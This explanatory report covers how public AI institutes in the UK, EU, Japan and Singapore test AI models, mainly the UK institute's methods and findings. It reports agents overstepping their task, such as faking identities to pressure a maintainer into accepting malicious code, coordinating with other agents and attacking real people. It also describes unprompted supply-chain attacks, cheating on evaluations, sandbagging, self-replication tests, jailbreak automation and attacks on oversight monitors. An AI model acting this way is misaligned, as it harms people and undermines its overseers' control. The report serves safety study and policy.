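# How public institutes in the UK, the EU, Japan and Singapore use AI evaluations in regulation

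## What are these four bodies, and what is an AI evaluation?

An AI evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do, what it tends to do, or what a determined user can make it do. The companies that build AI systems run such tests on their own products. Since 2023 governments have also run them, or arranged for others to run them, so that ministers and regulators do not have to rely only on what the companies tell them. Four public or publicly backed bodies do this work in different ways: the AI Security Institute in the United Kingdom, the European Union's AI Office, the Japan AI Safety Institute and Singapore's AI Verify Foundation.

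Only the EU AI Office can force a company to hand over a model. The British institute tests the most capable models by agreement with the companies that build them. The Japanese institute has so far mostly written guidance, and the Singaporean foundation connects businesses that use AI with private testing firms.

### Three kinds of evaluation

A capability evaluation measures the most that a model can do at a task when it has good tools and enough attempts. Suppose a tester wants to know whether a chatbot can prepare a family's tax return. A single attempt would reveal little about the limit of its ability, so a careful tester would give it a calculator, the tax office's guidance and the family's receipts, let it try twenty times, and rewrite the instructions whenever it made a mistake. Specialists call this work elicitation. Differences in elicitation are one reason why two competent teams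 can report different scores for the same model. A low score may mean that the model is weak or that the testers gave up too early.

A propensity evaluation measures what a model tends to do when it could act in several ways. For example, a user asks an AI assistant to book a table for six at a restaurant that takes parties of at most four. The assistant could report the problem or book two tables under false names. It is able to do either, so the tester repeats the request many times with varied wording and counts how often it does each.

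In a safeguard evaluation, the tester tries to get past a model's protections against misuse. For example, a homework helper for schoolchildren may have instructions to explain the subject but never to hand over a finished essay. The tester plays a pupil who claims to be a teacher, asks for the essay one sentence at a time, or makes the request in another language. It matters whether the trick works and how much time and skill it takes, because a protection is more useful if breaking it takes an expert a week rather than a child a minute.

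Governments ask the same questions about more serious risks. The British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. According to Computer Weekly's *Government renames AI Safety Institute and teams up with Anthropic*, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which then ran the institute, said the new name reflected the institute's focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons and cyber attacks. One kind of evaluation is rarely enough for these risks, because the danger depends both on whether a model knows something useful to an attacker, such as dangerous information about pathogens, and on whether its safeguards keep the attacker from getting it.

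### Models, applications and access

A model is the trained system. An application is a product built around a model by adding instructions, documents, filters and a screen for the user. For example, a hospital builds an application when it connects a general model to its patient records so that doctors can ask for summaries.

Tests of the model are relevant to every product that uses it, but they cannot show whether the hospital's tool works. If the tool leaves a drug allergy out of a summary, the fault may lie in the search through the records rather than in the model. Conversely, an application with narrow instructions and a strict filter can look harmless even though the underlying model can do far more. The AI Verify Foundation makes this distinction in its testing programme, the AI Assurance Sandbox, which covers applications but not their underlying models. It requires testing firms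 to be able to tell the two kinds of testing apart.

How much a tester can learn depends on access. With the least access, the tester uses the same public interface as any customer, either a chat window or a paid connection for programmers, and sees only the model's answers, with every safeguard switched on. A developer can give more access by lifting the limits on use, or by supplying a version without safeguards so that testers can measure the model's abilities without first having to bypass them. With still more access, testers also get inside information, such as the reasoning the model writes out before it answers or the design of its filters.

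The deepest access is to the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produces and determine how the model responds. A tester who has the weights can retrain the model, remove its safeguards or examine what happens inside it as it runs. Developers guard their weights closely because anyone who copies them has a copy of the model. But some companies publish theirs, so anyone can study these "open-weight" models without asking permission.

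In pre-deployment testing, testers receive a model before its release, while the developer can still change it easily. They need the developer's consent unless a law compels it to give them access. DSIT (2026) reported that the British institute had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models and had secured access agreements with the major developers of frontier models, which are the most capable general AI models available or in development at a given time.

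### The four bodies

The AI Verify Foundation is the oldest of the four. Singapore's government launched it in June 2023 to develop open-source software for testing AI. The British institute grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce. According to Markson in *Government AI taskforce to become an institute*, the government created the taskforce in April 2023 to build the first team inside a G7 government that could evaluate the risks of frontier models. It became an institute that November, when Britain hosted an international summit on AI safety.

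Japan followed quickly, opening its institute in February 2024 after Prime Minister Fumio Kishida gave the instruction in December 2023, according to the Cabinet Office's plan for strengthening the institute, *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）* (2026). The European Commission, the EU's executive, set up its AI Office by a decision of 24 January 2024. The AI Act, the EU law that the office helps to enforce, entered into force some months later, according to the OECD's register of AI policies.

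| | UK AI Security Institute | EU AI Office | Japan AI Safety Institute | AI Verify Foundation, Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founded | November 2023 | January 2024 | February 2024 | June 2023 |
| Parent | UK Cabinet Office | European Commission | IPA, a public technology agency | Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) |
| Staff | About 200, over 100 of them technical | More than 140 | About 30 | — |
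| Budget | £66m in 2025/26, then £60m a year planned; £120m more announced in October 2026 | Within the Commission's budget | ¥380m extra for fiscal 2024, ¥8.8bn extra for fiscal 2025 | — |
| What it tests | Frontier models | General-purpose AI models | Little itself so far; supplies guides and tools | Applications, through private testers |
| Can it compel access? | No | Yes, since 2 August 2026 | No | No |
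| Can it order anything? | No | Yes, including risk reduction and withdrawal | No | No |

The British institute's funding is easy to count twice because two published figures, £240 million and £66 million, both describe its yearly budget. A Bloomberg Opinion column in Mint in September 2026 said the institute received £240 million from the government in 2025 and has an annual budget of about £66 million. In DSIT's (2025) spending plans, the £240 million is the sum of four yearly allocations of £60 million, from 2026/27 to 2029/30, and the £66 million is the figure for 2025/26. DSIT described the allocations as enough to maintain current operations. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announces an additional £120 million for testing and technical standards but sets no period for it, so the annual amount can't yet be calculated.

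Japan's figures are smaller and less settled. The institute's 31 staff include people who also hold posts at other agencies, and both sums in the table come from supplementary budgets, which the government passes on top of the regular one. At the exchange rate Japan's Cabinet Office uses in its comparison with Britain, ¥380 million is about £2 million and ¥8.8 billion about £44 million. In December 2025 the prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, called for a staff of 200, to match the British institute. Under the Cabinet Office's roadmap, the institute would have 60 staff in fiscal 2026 and 100 by fiscal 2028. According to the same roadmap, as of April 2026 the institute had not been able to build evaluation tools or carry out evaluations by itself because it lacked people and money.

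Published figures for the size of the EU AI Office conflict. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026) puts its staff at approximately 60. The Commission's own figure is more than 140, including over 40 in the AI safety unit, according to a parliamentary answer by Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, reported in Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The Commission's figure is the better one to use, but it isn't limited to testers. The European Commission divides the office into six units, some of which work on robotics, health or the promotion of AI. The two units that deal with compliance and with the risks of the most advanced models employ 71 people between them, with about 40 more posts expected in 2027, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands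 Staffing*.

Japan's Cabinet Office groups the world's AI institutes by strategy. Britain and the United States have built the ability to evaluate AI within government. The EU works through law and the rules of its market. Singapore, Canada and South Korea draw on open-source software and the research community. Japan plans to borrow from all three approaches, with government and industry writing tests together and ministries getting technical help when they draft rules. The grouping is rough, since the British institute also publishes open-source testing software, but it explains why four bodies with similar names have such different staffs and powers.

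### Three points that sources confuse

The UK's AI Security Institute was part of DSIT until July 2026, and much of what has been published about it places it there. The UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, a fact sheet published on 22 July, sets out how the Prime Minister divided DSIT's functions among other departments. The Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister, took over responsibility for the institute. The government's main website lists the institute as part of the Cabinet Office, but the institute's own website still placed it under DSIT after the change. Kanishka Narayan, the minister responsible for AI, holds office in two departments. The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter to him dated 4 September, names both the Cabinet Office and the new Department for Business, Innovation,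 Science and Trade.

The Japan AI Safety Institute has its secretariat inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA), a public body under the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry and the Digital Agency. The IPA has changed its English name to Innovation Platform Agency and kept its initials, but a July 2026 slide deck by the institute uses the new name on some pages and a form of the old one on another (Japan AI Safety Institute, 2026). The IPA does not set the institute's policy alone. Twelve ministries and agencies take part, and a council under Japan's Cabinet Office decides the government's line on AI safety. In its annual report, the institute calls itself a virtual organisation and acknowledges that these layers make it hard to respond quickly. It is not a regulator either, and according to JD Supra's legal briefing *Post Election Japan*, it issues no fines or approvals.

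Singapore has two bodies that foreign writers often treat as one. The AI Verify Foundation works with IMDA, the government authority for telecommunications and media, on testing applications. The foundation can help a company that wants its product tested, but a place in the sandbox does not bring regulatory approval from the foundation, IMDA or any other regulator. The Singapore AI Safety Institute is a separate research body at Nanyang Technological University, and it represents the country in the international network of AI safety institutes. The institute has published reports on the network's joint tests, in which several countries examine the same models.

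### From a test to policy

Suppose testers find a prompt that gets a model to write working malware. The quickest response, the private fix, is to tell the developer, who can retrain the model or add a filter before criminals find the same prompt. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament, Narayan (2026) said that the British institute recommends such measures to developers and that its testing had found a large number of vulnerabilities in models. Outsiders can seldom check whether a particular vulnerability was fixed. The institute's staff work under strict non-disclosure agreements, according to the column in Mint, and the institute cannot require developers to fix what it finds.

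The finding is also useful to officials who plan the country's cyber defences. If one model can write working malware, others may soon be able to, so these officials need to know about it even after the developer has fixed the flaw in that model. The British institute's stated mission is to advise government, and it has moved to the UK Cabinet Office, the department that now leads on AI strategy. Its advice is not binding, so its effect depends on what ministers and security agencies do with it.

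Guidance and standards spread a test's method more widely than its result. Testers write down how they searched for a weakness, and companies can then repeat the search on their own products. Japan's institute publishes such guides, and Singapore's sandbox exists partly to supply material for future testing standards. A company may ignore these documents until a customer, an insurer or a law requires it to follow them.

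Of the four bodies, only the EU AI Office has legal enforcement powers. It supervises general-purpose AI models, the AI Act's term for models that can perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that other companies can build into many products. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand access to a model for evaluation, require the company to reduce a risk, impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover, or have the model taken off the market. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, technical talks with the companies remain the first choice, and the office may use its powers if those talks are not sufficient.

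## How does the UK AI Security Institute test a frontier model, and what has it found?

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) begins a test once the developer has voluntarily agreed to give it access to the model before release. In October 2026, UK minister Narayan confirmed that the institute was testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. On its blog, AISI also announces partnerships with Google DeepMind and Microsoft and describes voluntary work with Anthropic and OpenAI on the security of their models.

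The institute's testers may have to work fast. The institute published its findings on Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with strong hacking skills, six days after Anthropic announced it. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that no other government body outside the United States had received the model for safety testing. In September 2026 the institute's head, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee chair that it had also tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release, although Anthropic had not given it Mythos 5.1, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*.

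The institute said in an October 2024 post that it concentrated on AI systems likely to match or surpass the best existing ones in general ability. It also tests some open-weight models to learn how quickly new abilities spread beyond the leading companies.

For its most sensitive tests, the institute asks developers for more access than customers get. Developers usually release a model with classifiers, filters that detect and block dangerous requests. The institute can switch these filters off because developers treat it as a trusted testing partner, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (August 2026).

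### What the testers look for

The institute tests models for risks in six areas: cyber attacks, chemistry and biology, autonomy, loss of human control, weak safeguards, and effects on society, including a model's influence on its users. The method depends on the area. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), the simplest method is a set of questions or puzzles that software can mark. In cyber security, these are often "capture-the-flag" challenges, in which a model must find a weakness in a practice system and retrieve hidden text.

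When a model writes a protocol (the step-by-step instructions for a laboratory experiment), two other AI models grade it from 1 to 10. A score below 5 means that the protocol lacks at least one essential component and the experiment would fail. Because AI graders can be wrong, the institute also checked a selection of the protocols in a laboratory.

Other tests give the model a task to carry out as an agent, an AI system that uses software tools and takes many steps without a person directing each one. The institute places agents in simulated environments such as a cyber range, a practice computer network where it measures their hacking ability. To test safeguards, human experts write jailbreaks, prompts or techniques that get a model to answer requests it should refuse.

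Some tests use human volunteers. In an uplift study, one group attempts a task with a model's help and another without it, and researchers compare the results to measure how much the model helped. The institute also uses randomised trials to study effects on users, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot.

### Effort, repetition and human experts

Elicitation depends heavily on the scaffold, the software around the model that lets it run programs or split a large job into smaller ones. In late 2024, the best scaffolds raised the average success rate on a public software engineering test by almost 40% compared with the strongest model in a minimal set-up. AISI saw that gap shrink in later tests but could not tell whether scaffolds had become less important or the test had become too easy.

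Testers also decide how long a model may keep trying. They set the limit in tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. In the tests of Mythos Preview, AISI allowed up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt on easier cyber tasks and up to 50 million on harder ones. AISI reported that when it raised the limits in another study, the models solved harder tasks and the field appeared to advance at a different speed. A score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the token limit, and the institute acknowledges that it may generally underestimate what models can do.

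Models respond differently to the same instructions from one attempt to the next, so the institute repeats its tests. In the *Trends Report* it ran each task ten times per model unless it stated otherwise. Repetition is expensive when a single attempt lasts many hours. The institute has since published optstop, a tool that repeats a test until the estimate is precise or stable enough.

The institute compares models' scores with human performance. For biology and chemistry, it commissioned two private sets of more than 280 open-ended questions each and gave them to people with doctorates or equivalent experience, who scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. For cyber and software tasks, specialists estimate how long a skilled person would need, and the institute finds the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. Because these lengths are estimates rather than timed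 human attempts, a trend across many tasks is more reliable than the figure for any one task.

Before publishing, testers read what the model did as well as its score, because a model may reach the answer by cheating. The institute found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations. It leaves the details of high-risk tasks out of the published account to avoid helping attackers, so outside researchers can examine the method and the scores but cannot repeat the most sensitive tests exactly.

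### Inspect and the other open-source tools

The institute gives away much of the software it uses. The main tool is Inspect, which it released in spring 2024. With Inspect, a tester can write instructions for a model, connect it to tools, hold a conversation over several turns and have another model grade the answers. Universities and companies can use it to run their own tests without building everything from scratch.

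Additions include Inspect Evals, a collection of dozens of ready-made tests, and the Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit, which provides closed environments, or sandboxes, that keep an agent away from other computers. Inspect Scout and Transect help people examine transcripts, the records of what an agent did, which can be too long to read in full. HiBayES is a statistical method for analysing results, and ControlArena supports experiments on controlling an untrustworthy agent.

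The institute also tests sandboxes themselves. In March 2026 it released SandboxEscapeBench, which measures whether agents can break out of a sandbox. A month later its engineers put OpenClaw, an open-source agent, inside a sandbox on the institute's research platform. According to AISI, despite the engineers' precautions, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of the research.

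### The baseline of December 2025

The *Trends Report* combines two years of tests on more than 30 frontier systems, the newest from October 2025. It reports trends across these systems rather than ranking companies. It is a useful baseline because the institute applied similar tests to several generations of models.

In cyber security, models completed apprentice-level tasks, which suit a person with less than a year of experience, 50% of the time on average, up from just over 10% in early 2024. In 2025 the institute tested the first model able to complete tasks that typically require more than ten years of experience. The length of cyber tasks that models could complete alone rose from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025, doubling about every eight months.

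Progress in software was similar. The best models' success rate on tasks that would take a person an hour rose from below 5% in late 2023 to more than 40% by mid-2025.

Models first passed the expert baseline on the biology questions in 2024. By late 2025 the best exceeded it by up to 60%, which corresponds to a score of about 61%, compared with the experts' 38%. The models were also up to 90% better than experts at suggesting what had gone wrong in an experiment. They still struggled to design a plasmid (a small ring of DNA common in genetic engineering) from start to finish, because they made mistakes such as joining the pieces in the wrong order.

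An uplift study gave more direct evidence about what a novice can do with a model. AISI asked people without specialist training to write a protocol for recovering a virus. The odds of writing a feasible one were 4.7 times higher for those who used a frontier model than for those who had only the internet. The confidence interval runs from 2.8 to 7.9, so the effect is large even at the low end. However, participants only had to write the protocol, and a novice with a good protocol can still fail in the laboratory.

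The institute also tested the skills a model would need to escape human control. On simplified tests of self-replication, in which a model tries to copy itself to other computers, the success rate rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. Models could sometimes sandbag, or deliberately do badly on a test, when testers told them to. The institute had not yet seen evidence of a model spontaneously trying to sandbag or copy itself.

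Safeguards improved unevenly. For certain kinds of malicious request, experts needed 40 times as much effort to jailbreak one model as to jailbreak another released six months earlier. Yet the institute found vulnerabilities in every system it tested. It also found that over a third of UK citizens had used AI for emotional support or social interaction, and that models were becoming more persuasive.

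### How 2026 overtook the baseline

The cyber figures were the first to go out of date. AISI reported that in April 2026 Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. The model was also the first to complete The Last Ones, a cyber range that simulates a 32-step attack on a small company's network.

Mythos Preview completed that range in three of ten attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 later did the same. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed it in six of ten. The newer version also succeeded in three of ten attempts at Cooling Tower, a range with simulated industrial controls that no earlier model had solved, according to Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*.

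With only ten attempts, the rise from three successes to six is weak evidence that the newer version had improved. A model that solved the range 45% of the time would score three or lower in about a quarter of such tests, and six or higher in about another quarter. The success on Cooling Tower is better evidence. According to The Decoder, the model had earlier failed there because it stalled in the ordinary office network before reaching the industrial equipment, so that failure did not prove it could not attack such equipment.

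Both ranges were also easy targets in some respects, because they had no defenders or security software and models faced no penalty for actions that would set off alarms in a real company. In April the institute concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them.

Even so, AISI reported in May that the length of cyber tasks that models could complete alone was doubling every few months rather than every eight months, and that recent models had exceeded its previous trends. The institute kept raising its forecasts during the year, but progress still exceeded them, according to CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*.

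The gap between open-weight and closed models on cyber tasks has narrowed. In a comparison published in the summer, the institute found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on these tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, it had measured a gap of six to ten months. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* pointed out that open-weight models are cheaper to run and that nobody can stop a user from removing their safeguards, so defenders have less time to prepare once a new ability appears.

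The shorter gap between open-weight and closed models may not last. AISI cautioned that the result does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the sudden gains of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, later evaluated the open-weight Kimi K3 together and found that it trailed the leading closed American models in cyber security.

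The institute's 2026 studies outside cyber security dealt with narrower questions. In February it introduced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that produces jailbreaks against even the best-defended systems. This weakens the encouraging result from 2025, because a defence that takes a human expert many hours to break offers less protection if software can do the work.

In October the institute examined whether developers can make open-weight biology models safer by removing dangerous material from their training data. The filtering worked and did little damage to the models' other abilities, but its effect did not necessarily last after fine-tuning, in which a user trains the model further on new data. The institute's work on human influence included RealityTest, which tests in five languages whether AI systems disclose that they are AI when a user asks.

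### Zero Energy

April's targets were easy, so the institute built harder ones. Its hardest so far, Zero Energy, simulates a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The security company SpecterOps helped build it, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber security authority, reviewed the design. The work took five months.

The simulated company keeps its office, management and research systems in three separate groups, each with its own user accounts. It encrypts or signs internal traffic, reserves a special workstation for administrators and runs software that detects attacks on individual computers. The most important difference from earlier ranges is that the designers planted no route for the model to find. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the models found paths that nobody had intentionally created.

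Each model started on a computer connected to the network, without a username or password for the company's systems. The testers told it to gain administrative control of the research systems and prove it by producing a particular administrator credential. They gave it no hints, blocked internet access, disabled its cyber safeguards and separately monitored what it did.

The institute tested three OpenAI models, including a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra that it examined from 10 to 13 November 2026.

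| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs solved | None | 11 of 11 completed | 12 of 12 |
| Median time to solve | — | 42.6 hours | 15.4 hours |
| Median cost to solve | — | $429 | $168 |

A twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra ended early because of an unrelated infrastructure fault. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). Judging by the medians, both models cost $10 to $11 per hour of work, so the newer one was cheaper mainly because it finished sooner.

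Twelve successes in twelve attempts rule out a mediocre success rate fairly well, though they do not prove that the model always succeeds. A model that solved the range three times out of four would have only about a 3% chance of solving it twelve times in a row.

Both Astra models also surprised the testers by forming hypotheses about unfamiliar systems, designing experiments and building or repairing their own tools, behaviour the institute had not seen in its ranges before. The institute said the results supported OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical", the highest level of cyber risk in the company's safety framework. The institute had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

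The institute listed many caveats, including several about conditions that made the attack easier. A configuration error gave the models more initial access to internal systems than the designers had intended, so they could skip breaking in from outside. The institute described this as a position of "assumed compromise" (quoted by Mathur in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*).

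The testers had also turned off a Windows feature that protects passwords and other credentials, because it did not work well on simulated computers. The systems lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* reports that the network had automated protection but no security team or AI system to respond to an attack. The test therefore cannot show whether people watching for the models would detect them.

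The range also differs from a real company in ways that could make a real network harder or easier to attack. Zero Energy is small and keeps all its systems on its own premises, whereas most organisations rely on cloud services to manage accounts and security. It has no real users and none of the old, half-forgotten equipment that builds up in a working business. The goal was narrow, because obtaining one credential is only part of what a criminal or a spy would want to do.

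The institute also warned against treating the scores as an upper limit, because better scaffolds, larger budgets or human guidance could raise them. It did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. Infobae's *Dos modelos de OpenAI vulneraron solos una red simulada* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more computing power or a different set-up.

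Finally, the scores do not measure how the models perform as the public uses them. Outside the test, an attacker would have to get past the developer's safeguards and monitoring, gain initial access to the network, and evade any security team or act before it could respond.

These caveats weaken the test's evidence about real companies more than its evidence about progress. The configuration error and the missing defenders do not explain why both Astra models succeeded every time they finished while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Because of the result, the NCSC told organisations to review any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier.

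The institute plans to correct the error, strengthen the separation between systems and offer one starting position outside the network and one inside. It also intends to test models from other companies. But a range that takes five months to build can stop being a useful test within a few days. The institute said that, at the current pace, models may overtake new ranges before their designers finish them.

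### What a model does without instructions to attack

AISI's simulations with GPT-6 Astra, published in September 2026, were a propensity evaluation, unlike Zero Energy, in which the testers told the models to break in. AISI looked for supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker tampers with software that other people later install. It found that GPT-6 Astra carried out such activity without permission more often than earlier OpenAI models.

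Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that OpenAI had presented the model as more careful than its predecessor and better at respecting the limits of a task. That description and the test result could both be true, since a model may behave better in most situations and worse in a particular one. The simulation does not establish how often the behaviour would occur in ordinary use, but it does show that testers should look for other changes besides a rise in ability.

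### When the agents under test attacked real people

Two months earlier, agents in one of the institute's tests had done something similar on the live internet. The institute was comparing an existing cyber range with a new one, using seven models in 122 runs. It had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would, and had switched off the developers' cyber filters.

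On 28 July 2026, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test system. They stopped the runs and isolated the machines within about an hour. The investigation found that agents had taken unauthorised action against real people or organisations in ten runs. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to an open-source project. It created false identities and used them to pressure the project's volunteer maintainer to approve the change, but the maintainer refused. Agents also sent harmful files and messages to real people, and one left public notes offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. Later agents found the notes and used the accounts the first agent had left behind. The institute found no evidence that any of this caused harm, but acknowledged that in several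 cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

Mythos 5 acted outside its task in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of 35. These figures are not the models' normal rates of misbehaviour, because most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort by a single agent, and later agents found its notes, so the runs were not independent. The institute also could not be certain when the agents understood that they were acting in the real world rather than in a fictional exercise.

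The institute accepted part of the blame. In some runs, faulty instructions led the agent to conclude it could not solve the challenge without leaving the range, although agents with correct instructions also misbehaved. The testers had not told the agents to avoid real people, because they assumed the models' training made such an instruction unnecessary. Staff had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier, weaker models and did not reassess it soon enough. They also had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. The testers had left the route to the internet open, so the agents did not break out of their sandbox.

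The institute paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and promised three changes before resuming them. Staff must now justify internet access for each test instead of allowing it by default, and the network restricts what an agent can reach. New monitoring can flag or block actions outside the task during an evaluation. Designers must also assume that a capable model may exceed its instructions. They must limit the possible damage in advance and check that the task can be solved by the intended route.

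By 1 October the institute had made these changes, with support from the NCSC, and could resume most of its evaluation work, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). The institute described this as the first phase, with more security work to follow.

The November tests on Zero Energy took place with the internet off and separate monitoring in place. These precautions protect outsiders, but a model that cannot look up a manual or download a tool may score lower than it would for a real attacker with internet access. The institute now has to weigh the realism of each test against the danger of running it.

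## What does the British government do with the test results?

The AI Security Institute's results reach the developers of the models, the people who defend British computer networks, ministers, and the experts who write technical standards. The results are advisory. No British law requires a developer to submit a model for testing or to act on the findings.

### Repairs before release

The government uses the results most directly to help developers fix their models. In December 2025 Narayan, the AI minister, said the government was working with developers to find and fix vulnerabilities before the models were widely used, according to CIR Magazine's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ as systems advance*. A month later a minister told the House of Lords that AI models had become more secure because of the government's work with companies, the national security community and other countries, according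 to Parallel Parliament's *AI Systems* (2026), a transcript of the debate.

Neither statement includes a figure, nor does Narayan's reference in Parliament to a large number of vulnerabilities. If the institute reported 50 weaknesses, for example, the arrangement would be working well if developers fixed 45 of them before release and badly if they fixed five, but "a large number" would describe both cases.

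Even a full count would be imperfect evidence, because a developer can block 50 specific prompts without fixing the underlying weakness. Retesting after the repair would be more informative. The closest published result is a 40-fold difference in the effort needed to jailbreak two models, but it can't show how much of that difference came from the institute's advice and how much from the developer's own work.

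Some of the models tested are publicly known. In November 2025 AISI published lessons from testing three Anthropic models, including a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, for misalignment, or behaviour that conflicts with what people intended. In a House of Lords debate on 16 June 2026, a minister said that the institute had been able to test Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and a peer said that it had found ways around Fable 5's safeguards.

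The institute also looks for weaknesses in how companies supervise their own AI. In July 2026 it described how one of its teams attacks the internal monitors that developers use to watch their AI agents. A weakness in a monitor may matter more than a single jailbreak, because the developer relies on the monitor to detect problems that nobody predicted.

By established practice, a researcher who finds a software flaw tells the maker privately and allows time for a repair before publishing the details. In September 2025 the institute and the NCSC examined how far this practice could work for AI safeguards. Flaws in safeguards are often harder to fix permanently than flaws in code, because a filter that catches one wording of a dangerous request may miss another.

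The developer still decides whether to release the model. In 2024 the institute said it would not designate any AI system as safe or take responsibility for a release decision, according to Gilbert + Tobin's *Will UK's unique AI regulatory model survive its election*. That year a Commons committee asked the institute to name the models it had tested before release, summarise the results and disclose whether it had requested changes. If the institute published this information regularly, along with the developers' answers, outsiders could judge how often its advice leads developers to fix a model.

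### Warnings to people who defend networks

Because of the Zero Energy result, the NCSC advised organisations in December 2026 to review their older risk analyses. An organisation might have assumed in 2025 that only a skilled team could move through a well-separated network, and the simulation undermined that assumption.

This advice is useful to hospitals, banks and water companies that have no dealings with OpenAI, even if OpenAI's safeguards hold, because other developers may soon build equally capable models. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind closed ones on cyber tasks, anyone could download a model as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra by about the middle of 2027. The gap may change, so the date is a planning assumption rather than a forecast.

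Attackers were already using AI when the NCSC issued the advice. Prime Minister Andy Burnham told MPs that the NCSC had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined, according to LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*. He also said the speed and nature of a recent attack on the Department for Work and Pensions indicated that the attackers had used AI tools.

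The same abilities can help defenders. In spring 2026 the institute published work with the NCSC on how security teams can use advanced AI, and in July its engineers described using frontier models to search their own research platform for configuration errors.

### Advice to ministers

Results can also reach the prime minister directly. In late November 2026 the institute wrote to Burnham about the growing risks from AI, and on 30 November he read parts of the letter to the Liaison Committee, whose members are MPs who chair other committees. The letter described AI companies using AI to build their next models, at an accelerating pace. The institute was highly uncertain, but believed that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it.

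That judgement goes beyond what any test of a finished model can show. An evaluation can measure whether a model completes a long programming task, but how fast companies automate their own research also depends on their computing power, staff and how they organise the work. The letter's advice combines test evidence with a forecast and includes a statement of its uncertainty.

Burnham announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and promised to put AI safety at the top of the agenda when Britain leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists four aims for an international agreement, which he calls the Manchester Compact:

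- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- The public can be confident that AI is a force for good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

He also offered the institute's expertise to other countries. The institute is to publish proposed international standards for discussion before the next G20 meeting in Miami.

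The plan needs American support because most of the companies concerned are American. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reported that President Donald Trump, unlike Burnham, has dismissed the need for international guardrails. It put the budget of the institute's American counterpart at about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British institute's. Britain therefore has the larger public testing body but little direct authority over the companies whose models it tests.

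The institute also advises the government on subjects other than extreme risks. In February 2026 it published a pilot study with the government's new Future of Work Unit on how much AI models raise workers' productivity in common tasks.

### Best practice that nobody has to follow

Burnham told the United Nations General Assembly on 22 September 2026 that Britain would work towards principles and standards for developing the most capable AI systems securely and with appropriate transparency. Three weeks later the AI Security Institute published its contribution, *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026). The paper draws on three years of testing and on work with industry and the institute's American counterpart, by then called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

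The paper argues that progress has outpaced several of companies' risk management practices, and that risks now appear earlier, while a model is still in development. In July 2026, for example, agents in a test at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and agents in the institute's own test attacked real people and organisations. An evaluation just before release would have come too late to prevent harm like the Hugging Face break-in, because the agents were already in use inside the company.

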